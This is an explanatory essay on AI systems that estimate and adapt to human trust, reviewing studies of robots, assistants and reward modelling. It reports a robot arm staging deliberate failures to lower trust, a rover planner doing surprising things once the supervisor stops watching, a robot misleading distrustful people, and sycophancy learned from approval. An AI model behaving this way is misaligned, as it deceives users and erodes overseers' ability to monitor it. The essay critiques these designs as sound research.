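# Training AI systems to recognise how far people trust them

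## Trust, trustworthiness and the difference between them

A trust-adaptive AI system continually estimates how far a person trusts it and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Researchers in robotics and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have built such systems to correct misplaced trust. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them, have warned that a system may learn to look trustworthy without being so if training rewards it whenever people judge it trustworthy.

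Take a doctor who reads a patient's symptoms and settles on a diagnosis. An AI assistant proposes a different one, which happens to be right, but the assistant got an earlier case wrong and the doctor has discounted its advice ever since. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, put medical doctors in roughly this position with a simulated assistant. Where a doctor's own first answer differed from the assistant's correct one, doctors with low trust kept to their mistake 68% of the time, against 40% otherwise. High trust did damage in the other direction: those doctors switched to 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. (The doctors reported their own trust and nobody assigned it to them, so these figures show a correlation.)

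Suppose the assistant detects the doubt. It could supply evidence by pointing to the symptoms that fit its diagnosis and not the doctor's, and by linking to the clinical guideline. It could also sound surer by dropping its hedges and raising the confidence on the screen from 85% to 99%. Either might persuade the doctor to accept the right answer. But the assistant has only a probability that its answer is correct, so whatever it does when a user doubts a correct answer, it will also do when a user doubts a wrong one. If the diagnosis is wrong, the guideline gives the doctor a chance to catch the error, whereas a more confident tone makes the doctor less likely to notice it.

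In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. An explanation is therefore not necessarily evidence the user can check, and a fluent one can increase reliance much as a confident voice does. Sources help only people who open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in which participants rarely did.

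### Trust, reliance and the two kinds of trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve that person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most researchers on automation use this definition. Vulnerability here means that the person could come to harm if the agent does not help. Someone who asks a chatbot for a limerick has nothing at stake, so strictly speaking the request does not involve trust.

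Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the advice, leaving the autopilot on or no longer checking. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. They object to defining trust as behaviour, because other things also affect behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely equally on advisers they trust to different degrees. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Their reliance alone would not have shown this difference in trust.

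"Trustworthiness" has two meanings, and conflating them causes much confusion. Actual trustworthiness is how far a system has the competence, good aims and honesty that would justify trust. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of this, based on whatever they can observe. Everett and colleagues conclude that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it, because trust comes from the impressions people form.

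People treat AI systems as things they can trust. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues discuss, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all. They argue that trust requires a partner who can act from goodwill or answer to commitments, so a person can only rely on an AI system, as one relies on a chair. They may be right about what trust ought to mean, but estimating users' trust only requires that users have the attitude, even if it is misplaced.

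### Ability, benevolence and integrity

What would make a system worth trusting? The usual answer comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust a little differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and give it three grounds:

- Ability is skill within some domain. A firm may trust a gifted analyst with its figures and still not send him to its most important client.
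- Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Strict devotion to profit at any cost would not qualify, unless the other person happened to accept that principle.

Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. A mentor who knows the profession well can help but may not, and an honourable mentor may lack the knowledge. One who has both qualities but no attachment to the employee might hear about a mistake in confidence and use it for the company's benefit. A kind mentor without ability could tell the wrong people about the mistake and wreck the employee's career. A perceived lack of any one of these qualities can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues allow that some trust can develop when one of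 them is weak.

Lee and See adapt the list to machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why someone built it). Performance is the easiest to study because researchers can score answers, and much of the experimental work examines nothing else. Srinivasan and Thomason say explicitly that they study only trust in the assistant's performance. We can learn little from such results about whether people can judge a system's honesty.

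The definition of benevolence sets aside any profit motive. The mentor gets nothing for helping, whereas a system whose training rewards it for winning trust does gain from being trusted. Mayer and colleagues cite research from the 1950s on persuasion in which speakers were considered less trustworthy if they had something to gain by lying.

### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

The natural aim is for people's trust in a system to match its capability, and Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They plot trust against the capability of the automation, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads people to misuse a system. Undertrust, which they call distrust, lies below it and leads people to leave a good system idle. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for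 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of undertrust is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Trust can match trustworthiness on average and still be miscalibrated. Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that it reflects how trustworthy the system is in a particular function at a particular moment. An assistant might summarise contracts well but invent case law. A lawyer who trusts it moderately for both tasks trusts it too little for summaries and too much for case law, even if the average is about right. Trust-adaptive systems often use a single number, which can't show these differences. The study with the doctors used one rating from 0 to 10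 for the assistant as a whole.

Calibration also doesn't measure why a person trusts a system. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) focus on that cause in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that trust always concerns a contract, meaning a particular thing the system is supposed to do, such as diagnose correctly or not discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person's trust is warranted if that ability causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

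Their example is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together, since a well-funded project can pay for both. But if a user trusts the model because of its interface, the model could get worse and the user would trust it just as much. An experimenter can test for this by measuring people's trust, changing the system's real trustworthiness, either by handicapping it or by replacing it with something that is always right, and then measuring trust again. How much trust changes shows how much of it was warranted. The test suits ability, which an experimenter can raise or lower, but it is much harder to see how to do the same with benevolence or integrity.

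Jacovi and colleagues remark that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but on their own causal definition trust can be calibrated without being warranted. Suppose the assistant's surer tone raises the doctor's trust to about the level the assistant deserves. On Lee and See's graph this is an improvement, but by the causal test the new trust is unwarranted, because the same tone would have produced it for a worse assistant. This trust does no harm until the assistant gets worse or the doctor meets a case the assistant handles badly.

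### How a person arrives at a judgement

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes the process linking a system's actual trustworthiness to a person's perception of it. The model is adapted from psychologists' accounts of how people judge one another. When you meet a talkative stranger in bright clothes and conclude that she is an extravert, you are using her talk and clothes to infer a trait you cannot see.

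In the model, a system's actual trustworthiness is how well its characteristics meet a person's standards, so it can differ between two people who use the same product. These characteristics include its accuracy on some set of data, the company behind it and the material it learned from. If a novice and an expert both want better results than they would get alone, 85% accuracy may be enough for the novice, while the expert needs 95%. A system can also perform differently for different people. A melanoma detector that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin is trustworthy for a patient with light skin who requires 90% accuracy, but not for a patient with dark skin who requires the same.

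People cannot observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly. They infer it from cues, which are observable features such as an accuracy figure, an error message, an explanation, a company logo or a tone of voice. A person detects some of these cues and weighs them to form a perception of the system's trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues hold that the accuracy of this perception depends on four things, two relating to the system and two to the person.

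A cue's relevance is how closely it correlates with actual trustworthiness. Past performance on the same task is highly relevant. People respond strongly to a humanlike manner even though it is not highly relevant, since a designer can give one to any system, trustworthy or not.

Availability is whether the person can access the cue. For example, the quality of the training data might settle whether a system is trustworthy, but most users have no access to that information.

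Detection is whether the person notices an available cue. Hurry, mood or a pale hyperlink may be enough to hide it.

Utilisation is whether the person interprets and weighs the cue properly. Lay people tend to weigh a few of their own experiences more heavily than the results of large-scale testing, and an error early in an acquaintance affects their judgement more than the same error later.

A failure at any of these points makes the judgement unreliable. Cues can also come from outside the system. Certification labels and colleagues' recommendations pass on somebody else's assessment, along with that person's standards and mistakes, and occasionally a fraud, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The model is a conceptual proposal supported by other researchers' experiments, and it does not quantify how much each factor contributes.

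In the doctor's case, the link to the guideline provides a relevant cue. The assistant's tone can be one too, if the assistant sounds sure when it is likely to be right and hesitant when it is not. But once it starts to sound surer because the doctor doubts it, its tone no longer reflects its chance of being right, and the doctor may take a long time to find out.

In the model, a person who has assessed a system may also think that it meets some standard, think that it fails it, or not know. A single trust score hides these differences. A doctor who gives the assistant 4 out of 10 because she has never used it needs a different reply from a colleague who gives it 4 because he has caught it in two errors.

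### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes part of how chatbots respond. The developer starts with a language model already trained to continue text. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why chatbots explain their answers without being asked, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. If they are right, developers have trained chatbots to do something that makes people rely more on wrong answers, possibly without thinking about trust.

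People cannot rate all the answers that such training needs, so developers train a second system, the reward model, to predict their ratings. It gives each answer a score, $r$. In the standard method, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Developers fit the scores to people's recorded choices and then use them as the reward. The scores can be no better than those choices, which depend on the cues that raters could see and had time to weigh. The reward model learns something close to actual quality when raters can check the answers, but otherwise it learns what quality looks like to them. For some tasks, developers can avoid this problem by using a program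 to mark the answers, such as a set of tests that code has to pass.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a chatbot might praise a business plan with an obvious flaw, or apologise and withdraw a correct answer because the user disputes it. Human ratings can encourage this even when raters do not want flattery. A rater who holds a false belief will tend to mark an answer that agrees with it as more accurate, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Of the three grounds, the sycophantic answer gives up integrity to appear benevolent. The system yields to the user, whereas in the doctor's case it insists in a surer tone. Both replies respond to the person's attitude, although the evidence has not changed.

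### Detecting trust, adapting to it, optimising for it

Arguments about systems that respond to trust often go wrong because they treat three separate tasks as one.

Detecting trust means estimating it from a questionnaire, the person's behaviour or bodily sensors. A detector succeeds if its estimate is accurate. Detection alone does not change what the user sees.

A system adapts when it follows a rule that turns its estimate of trust into behaviour. The rule may aim to lower trust. When users reported high trust, Srinivasan and Thomason had their assistant show reasons why its own recommendation might be wrong, and they judged this approach by users' final decisions. Their study also shows that a system can adapt without detecting trust automatically, since the assistant relied on ratings that users gave after each problem. When the researchers tried to infer trust from features of the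 interaction instead, none of their methods reliably identified moments of low and high trust.

Optimising for trust means treating trust itself as success in training or planning. An assistant that is right 71% of the time, as the well-calibrated simulated assistant in that study was, could be given either of two rewards. The first gives it a point when the user's final decision is correct, so persuading the user helps its score when it is right and loses it a point when it talks someone out of a correct answer. The second rewards the user's trust, so persuading the user also raises its score in the 29% of cases where it is wrong, at least until the user finds out. Users in the experiment found out at once because they saw the correct answer after every problem, but in ordinary life people often never learn whether the advice they received was right.

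An intermediate design would reward a small gap between users' trust in a system and its actual trustworthiness. The developer would need to measure trustworthiness independently, because an estimate of users' trust doesn't show whether the system deserves it. Training on approval can push a system towards winning trust even if the developer never estimates anyone's trust.

People who accept detection and adaptation but reject the trust reward hold the human-factors position that a machine should detect misplaced trust and correct it, whether users trust it too much or too little. Those who also accept the reward treat human trust as a proper goal for a machine, on the grounds that people will not use a good system they distrust. The alignment warning is aimed at the reward, but it also applies to adaptation when developers judge an adaptive system by how trusting its users become. A stricter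 position is to reject even detection, because once a trust score exists, somebody would be tempted to train on it. One could also reject detection because the estimates may not be good enough to act on.

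## The case for machines that estimate trust in order to correct it

Researchers who want machines to estimate trust start from the problems caused by overtrust and undertrust. Designers usually respond to both by making the machine easier to understand, with explanations, clearer displays and better training. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, think that both sides of a good team need to adjust. The machine should measure the person's state and change its behaviour as the work goes on, much as people correct each other's misunderstandings during a conversation. It would "dampen" trust that is too high and "repair" trust that is too low.

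On this view, to choose a suitable message a system must estimate how far the user trusts it, because a warning that alerts a complacent user may put off a sceptical one.

That last claim needs testing, since help that is the same for everybody can also correct trust. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants supervised four drones that identified targets. When one drone was right only 70% of the time, participants who knew each drone's accuracy still checked the three perfect drones more often than people whose drones were all perfect. Losing trust in one drone had lowered their trust in the others. Participants checked the drones best when they had both accuracy feedback and training, neither of which involved estimating anyone's trust. The case for trust estimates therefore depends on whether adapting to individuals works better than giving everybody the same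 help.

### Following trust through successes and failures

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, list what a robot needs to take trust into account: a model of how experience changes trust, a model of how trust changes behaviour, and a method for choosing actions based on both.

A simple model of how experience changes trust comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Its shape depends on two quantities. One of them, $\alpha$, stands for the person's positive experience of the robot, and the other, $\beta$, for negative experience. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

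$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Each success adds a fixed amount to $\alpha$, and each failure adds a fixed amount to $\beta$. The two amounts can differ, and they vary from person to person.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 2, so trust is 2/4, or 0.5. A success worth 1 raises $\alpha$ to 3 and trust to 3/5, or 0.6. A failure worth 2 then raises $\beta$ to 4, and trust falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. After one success and one failure, the person trusts the robot less than at the start. Guo and Yang found that failures weighed more than successes for most people in their data.

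In the model, trust also changes less as experience accumulates. A failure worth 2 lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.33 for someone who starts with success and failure scores of 2 each, but only to 0.48 for someone whose scores have already reached 20 each.

Where trust ends up depends on the robot's reliability $r$ and on the weights of a success and a failure, $w^s$ and $w^f$:

$$\text{long-run trust} = \frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s+(1-r)\,w^f}$$

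If a person gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 2, their trust settles at 0.82 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.54 for one that succeeds 70% of the time. If we can read trust on the same scale as reliability, which is a large assumption, this person will undertrust both robots however long they watch them, and that supports the case for correction.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had searched for threats with four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each participant, the researchers learned typical values from the other 38 people, then tuned the model with that participant's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models simplified to use the same information. The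 model did not fit some people, whom Guo and Yang call "oscillators" if their ratings swung widely and "disbelievers" if their trust stayed low whatever the drones did.

*TIP* (2023) extends the same method to teams. A person who learns that a teammate trusts the robot more than they do gains some second-hand positive experience, in proportion to how far they trust the teammate. The extension assumes that teammates report their trust honestly.

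Both models require data on whether the robot succeeded. A drone operator soon sees whether there was a threat, but a chatbot usually can't tell whether its answer was right, so it could count only the failures that somebody pointed out.

### Planning around something the robot cannot see

A robot that can predict trust still has to decide what to do about it. The usual tool for making a series of decisions under uncertainty is a Markov decision process. The designer lists the possible states of the world and the robot's possible actions, and specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and how much reward each step brings. A planning algorithm then looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions, that brings the most reward over the whole task, even if that means accepting a small loss now for a larger gain later.

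In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the robot cannot see part of the state. It assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and revises these probabilities after every observation, much as a card player uses the bets to infer an opponent's hand. An action can therefore be worth taking for the information it provides as well as for its reward.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, made trust the hidden part of the state and called the result a trust-POMDP. Their robot arm clears three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass off a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can leave it alone or step in and move the object themselves. The team earns these points:

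| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can see which objects are left. It cannot see the person's trust, which the model puts at one of seven levels, so it infers trust from whether the person steps in. In the model, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed. If that probability is $b$, the chance that the person leaves the robot alone is

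$$\sigma\big(b\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big)$$

where the two $r$ terms are the points for success and failure, and $\sigma$ is the same function that turns scores into probabilities in a reward model.

A doubter might give the robot a 60% chance of success with any object, and a believer 90%. By this formula, the doubter lets the robot take the glass 14% of the time and the believer 86%. With a bottle the figures are 65% and 71%, since nobody loses anything if the robot drops one. If the robot starts by considering the two kinds of person equally likely, it learns more about trust when the person has more to lose. Being stopped at the glass raises the probability that the person is a doubter from 50% to 86%, while being stopped at a bottle raises it only to 55%.

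Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. Knowing a person's trust only slightly improved predictions of when they would step in. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose from −156.4 to −153.4, but the model that included trust also had more parameters to adjust.

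Trust affects the team's score only because a person who trusts the robot lets it earn 3 points for the glass. The planner will therefore raise, lower or ignore trust, whichever earns the team the most points in the long run.

### Bottles first and glass last

To test whether this helps, Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP robot with a "myopic" robot whose model of people did not include trust. In an online study that again used videos, 101 people worked with the trust-POMDP robot and 100 with the myopic one. Another 20 people worked with a real arm in the laboratory, ten with each version. In both studies the robot succeeded at everything participants let it do, so stepping in always lowered the team's score.

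The myopic robot went for the glass first because it was the most valuable object, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles. People with little trust mostly let it try a bottle because they had nothing to lose, and each success raised their trust before it reached for something breakable. Online, participants stepped in 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass than with the myopic robot. In the laboratory, nobody stopped the trust-POMDP robot at the can, and participants stepped in 71% less often at the glass. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly more points in both studies.

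Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues explain that early successes raise trust more than late ones, so people who let the myopic robot move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust in it. The other robot scored better because it reached for the glass when people were more willing to allow it.

These results show that planning with a model of trust can beat planning without one. They are weaker evidence that estimating each individual's trust helps. During the experiments the robot estimated each person's trust from the model, without access to any questionnaire, but neither study included a robot that took the safest objects first for everyone. Such a robot might have done as well, at least on a task with five objects.

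### Failing on purpose

A robot that never fails cannot be overtrusted on this task. Chen and colleagues therefore simulated a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so that the human-robot team does best if the person takes it. With no other change, the planner sent the robot to the glass first, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to step in.

The researchers then allowed the robot to fail deliberately at any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is already low, and the robot can go on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person leaves it alone, the robot infers high trust, deliberately fails at the bottles and reaches for the glass last. By then the person has seen enough failures that they are likely to take over.

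Failing at all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points. Letting the robot try the glass loses 7.8 points on average, since it has a 90% chance of losing 9 and a 10% chance of gaining 3. The failures are therefore worthwhile if they make the person about 12 percentage points more likely to step in. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that tried to keep trust as high as possible. This is a clear example of the human-factors position, because the planner lowers the person's trust when it is too high. However, no participant worked with a robot that followed this policy.

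An obvious objection is that a staged failure is a deception. The person sees a bottle fall and wrongly concludes that the robot cannot hold bottles, and the robot's plan depends on that false belief. Chen and colleagues reply that human teammates can tell each other what to expect, but their robot arm cannot speak. They could add that the person ends up with a correct belief about the glass, and that everyone is better off if the glass doesn't break.

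This reply explains why the planner chose failure but does not justify the choice. An arm that cannot speak could still have a warning light or a card on the table saying that it drops glasses, or it could leave the glass where it is. The planner had none of these options because the designers required the robot to pick up one of the remaining objects at every step. An honest warning would also have been better by the planner's own standard, since the team would not have lost any bottles.

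A correct belief about the glass also does not make up for the false one about the bottles. Staging failures works because the model treats trust as a single number for the whole robot, so failures with one object lower trust in how it will handle another. This deliberately produces the kind of spillover that de Visser and colleagues' drone operators suffered from. The model also assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Once a person learns that some failures are staged, they can no longer learn much from any failure, and the robot loses its main way to correct their trust.

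The objection applies to one method of lowering trust, and a designer can meet it by leaving staged failures out of the robot's options and adding honest signals. But other planners could also mislead people without being programmed to, as this robot did when it searched for the highest team score. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, a robot similarly gave people the opposite of good advice because it expected them to defy it.

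### Building trust early and using it later

Chen and colleagues' robot gains trust through easy successes. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) deals with a different problem, a competent robot that does things its supervisor does not expect. For example, the robot's map may show a passage that the supervisor's map lacks. If the robot takes the passage, the supervisor may think it has gone wrong and stop it.

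The robot can choose between kinds of plan. An "explicable" plan is the one the supervisor expects, or one the robot has explained well enough for it to make sense. It costs more, either because the route is longer or because explaining takes effort. The optimal plan is the cheapest on the robot's own map, but it may look like a mistake. (The theory also allows compromises between the two, which the experiment left out.)

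The planner treats each level of trust as a state and chooses a kind of plan for each. Supervisors watch less as their trust grows. Trust rises by a level if the robot follows the expected plan. It also rises if the robot follows a surprising plan while nobody is watching, because the supervisor sees only that the robot reached its goal. If the supervisor sees the robot following a surprising plan, trust may fall, and the supervisor is likely to stop the robot before it finishes.

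One demonstration simulated a Mars rover supervised by an astronaut whose trust had four levels, with values of 0, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.76. The chance that the astronaut watched the rover was 1 minus the trust value, so a surprising plan had a 74% chance of losing trust at the second level but only a 24% chance of being seen at the top level. The best policy was to do what the astronaut expected at the lower three levels and take the lowest-cost plan at the top. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always did what the astronaut expected.

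Zahedi and colleagues also recruited 79 people, mostly students, to supervise a robot over ten rounds as it fetched coffee on an office map. In each round, participants could monitor the robot or label images for extra points, but they lost points if they chose labelling and the robot failed. They reported their trust in a questionnaire after each round, so the robot did not have to estimate it. The trust-aware robot used the expected plan at the two lower levels of trust and the most efficient plan at the two higher ones. Other groups had a robot that always followed the expected plan, always followed the most efficient plan, or chose at random.

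By the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the lowest-cost plan. Trust grew even faster when the robot always did what people expected, but that group's average cost, which combined the robot's plans and the participants' monitoring time, was 3,170, against 156 for the trust-aware group. The size of this gap deserves some caution because costs in the higher-cost group varied so much that their standard deviation was larger than their mean, and the designers had assigned some actions, such as crossing rubble, up to 245 times the cost of an ordinary step.

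Unlike the trust-POMDP, this planner never has a reason to lower trust. It gains the supervisor's trust and then uses it to do things the supervisor would have stopped. That is harmless if the robot's model of the task is correct, and Zahedi and colleagues state that they assume it is. For cases where the model might be wrong, they suggest giving the planner a probability of failing unobserved and a heavy penalty for such failures, so that it stops short of winning complete trust. Someone would still have to choose that probability. If it is set too low and the robot's model is wrong, the supervisor will have stopped watching when watching would help.

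*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) presents a more recent planner that also tries to balance trust against other goals. It is for robots that meet the same people repeatedly and need to influence what they do. Robots using earlier planners kept their influence by behaving unpredictably, which made people trust them less. In a user study, people trusted the BAIT robot more than robots planned for influence alone, and it avoided the loss in task performance seen in robots planned only for trust.

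### Advice that depends on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason, whose results on doctors with high and low trust opened the discussion of misplaced trust above, ran the clearest test of whether adapting to a person works better than treating everyone alike. In one task, doctors read descriptions of patients' symptoms and chose a diagnosis from four conditions. In the other, lay people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions, choosing between the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated assistant, answering alone first and then again after seeing its advice. On their own, the doctors were right 74% of the time and the lay people 67%. For the science questions, the researchers also tried an overconfident assistant, which was right 64% of the time instead of 71%.

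After each problem, users rated their trust from 0 to 10. When the rating was below 5, the assistant added three or four sentences supporting its next recommendation. When the rating was above 8, it added reasons why its recommendation might be wrong. The researchers tested the two kinds of added text separately. In each test, one group never saw the text, one saw it on every problem, and one saw it only when their trust crossed the threshold. Each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

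When the user's first answer differed from the assistant's, under-reliance is the share of correct advice that the user then rejected, and over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the user then accepted. Total inappropriate reliance is the sum of the two rates. The changes below compare adaptive explanations with no explanations when trust was low or high.

| | Supporting reasons at low trust | Opposing reasons at high trust |
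|---|---|---|
| Error each was meant to reduce | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The ranges cover doctors and lay people with each version of the assistant. The total matters most, because if supporting reasons had only made people more inclined to agree, they would have reduced one error and increased the other by as much.

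The group that saw explanations on every problem did not do as well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate, and on the science questions with the well-calibrated assistant, they increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that those users had seen too many misleading explanations and stopped believing them. Opposing reasons also helped less when they appeared every time. The table-clearing studies lacked this comparison between constant and adaptive help, which favours adaptation. Users made more accurate decisions when both measures were combined in one session than with either alone.

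A further study with 60 lay people replaced the simulated assistant with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was low or high, adaptive explanations raised the accuracy of final decisions from 58% to 68%. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust from 56% to 42%.

The researchers also tried slowing people down. Inappropriate reliance fell when users with high trust had to wait ten seconds before deciding. For users with low trust, the assistant displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds although it was doing no extra reasoning. This small deception did not help, whereas giving people reasons they could weigh did.

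Even the honest version of such a system raises a question about honesty, because the assistant selects reasons for their effect on the user, though each may be true. It gives the same recommendation and confidence figure but adds reasons for or against the recommendation depending on the user's last trust rating. Srinivasan and Thomason reject using such a system to misrepresent what the AI believes. They also encourage designers to tell users that it is modelling their trust, which would let users ask for the opposing reasons.

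A more practical limit is that the assistant responds to very high or very low trust, which is not always misplaced. In these experiments, extreme trust and misplaced trust nearly coincided. An assistant that is right 71% of the time rarely deserves trust above 8 out of 10, particularly from doctors who do slightly better alone. If it were right 99% of the time, high trust would be appropriate, and reasons against its advice would mostly lead people away from correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that a better rule would compare trust with how trustworthy the assistant is.

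The best evidence for adapting to trust comes from the assistant, which relied on users' own ratings and so skipped the difficult step of estimating trust. Robotics research often still treats estimation and adaptation separately. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes models that predict people's trust preferences from how they behave near a robot, but leaves adapting the robot's behaviour to a live estimate for future work.

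### A robot that responds to frustration

In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had a robot read people's mood, rather than their trust, and adapt to it without human help. In their pilot study, participants searched for a missing laboratory robot with the help of Misty, a small talking robot. They first picked a suspect out of 24 by asking Misty yes-or-no questions, then used technical logs to work out where the missing robot was. A neutral version of Misty answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. A responsive version looked for signs of frustration or hesitation in what people said and offered encouragement and suggestions without being asked.

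Speech recognition failed so badly for five of the 29 participants that no real conversation took place. Among the remaining 24, the 14 who worked with the responsive robot trusted it much more than the ten who worked with the neutral one. Average trust scores out of 100 were 67 against 39 on one questionnaire and 77 against 59 on another. Accuracy on the tasks was 66% against 60%, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Heron and Lau included all 29 people, the estimated advantage in trust shrank to about 7 points on each scale, and they could no longer rule out that there was no advantage.

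People may have had some reason to trust the responsive robot more. It gave helpful guidance in 84% of its turns, against 68% for the neutral one. Its participants also did better on the task that depended on the robot's help. With the responsive robot, 9 of 14 found the suspect, compared with 3 of 10 with the neutral one, though with so few people this too could be chance. But the responsive robot also offered encouragement in 36% of its turns and expressed empathy in 13%, while the neutral robot did neither. Across participants, expressions of empathy were correlated with higher trust on both questionnaires, while accuracy was not significantly correlated with either overall score.

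The study is too small to separate the effect of better help from the effect of a warmer manner. It does show that a machine can gain trust by responding to a person's state, without correcting anything. The robot's policy tied its encouragement to how frustrated people seemed. To calibrate their trust, it would also have needed to consider how good its help was.

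## The case for making human trust the goal

The planners described so far use trust only as a means to help the robot act. Some researchers propose rewarding the machine for trust itself. They reason that trust won by deceit eventually collapses, so over a long enough period the most reliable way to be trusted is to be trustworthy. The narrow version adds a reward for trust to a robot's ordinary task, to stop it from misleading people, while the broad version makes trust the only goal of a very capable AI system.

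### A robot that profits from distrust

Guo and colleagues simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends wearing protective gear or leaving it off, and the person decides. Gear slows the team down, but a threat injures anyone who goes without it. With injury and lost time converted into points, each site costs the team:

| | Gear on | Gear off |
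|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Trust is represented by the Beta model above, and the chance that the person follows the advice equals their trust. The researchers tried two assumptions about what people do when they don't follow it. Under "disuse", they ignore the robot and go by their own information about the danger. Under "reverse psychology", they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

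Reverse psychology makes a distrustful person as easy to steer as a trusting one. Suppose the robot finds a site safe and its goal is for the person to leave the gear off. If the person's trust is 0.8, the robot can recommend leaving it off and succeed 80% of the time. If trust is 0.2, it can recommend wearing the gear and also succeed 80% of the time, because the person tends to do the opposite. The robot does worst at 0.5, where either recommendation works half the time, so the planner gets better results by pushing trust toward either extreme.

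In the simulation, trust was quicker to lower than to raise, because a failure counted twice as much as a success. Each piece of bad advice also made the person more likely to defy the next one. The best plan was therefore to mislead people whose trust was low, and even some whose trust was slightly above half.

When the robot assumed disuse, it gave honest advice, since misleading people who will ignore you gains nothing.

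### Paying the robot for trust

To stop the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking reward:

$$R_t(k)=R_m(k)+\lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(A_k)$$

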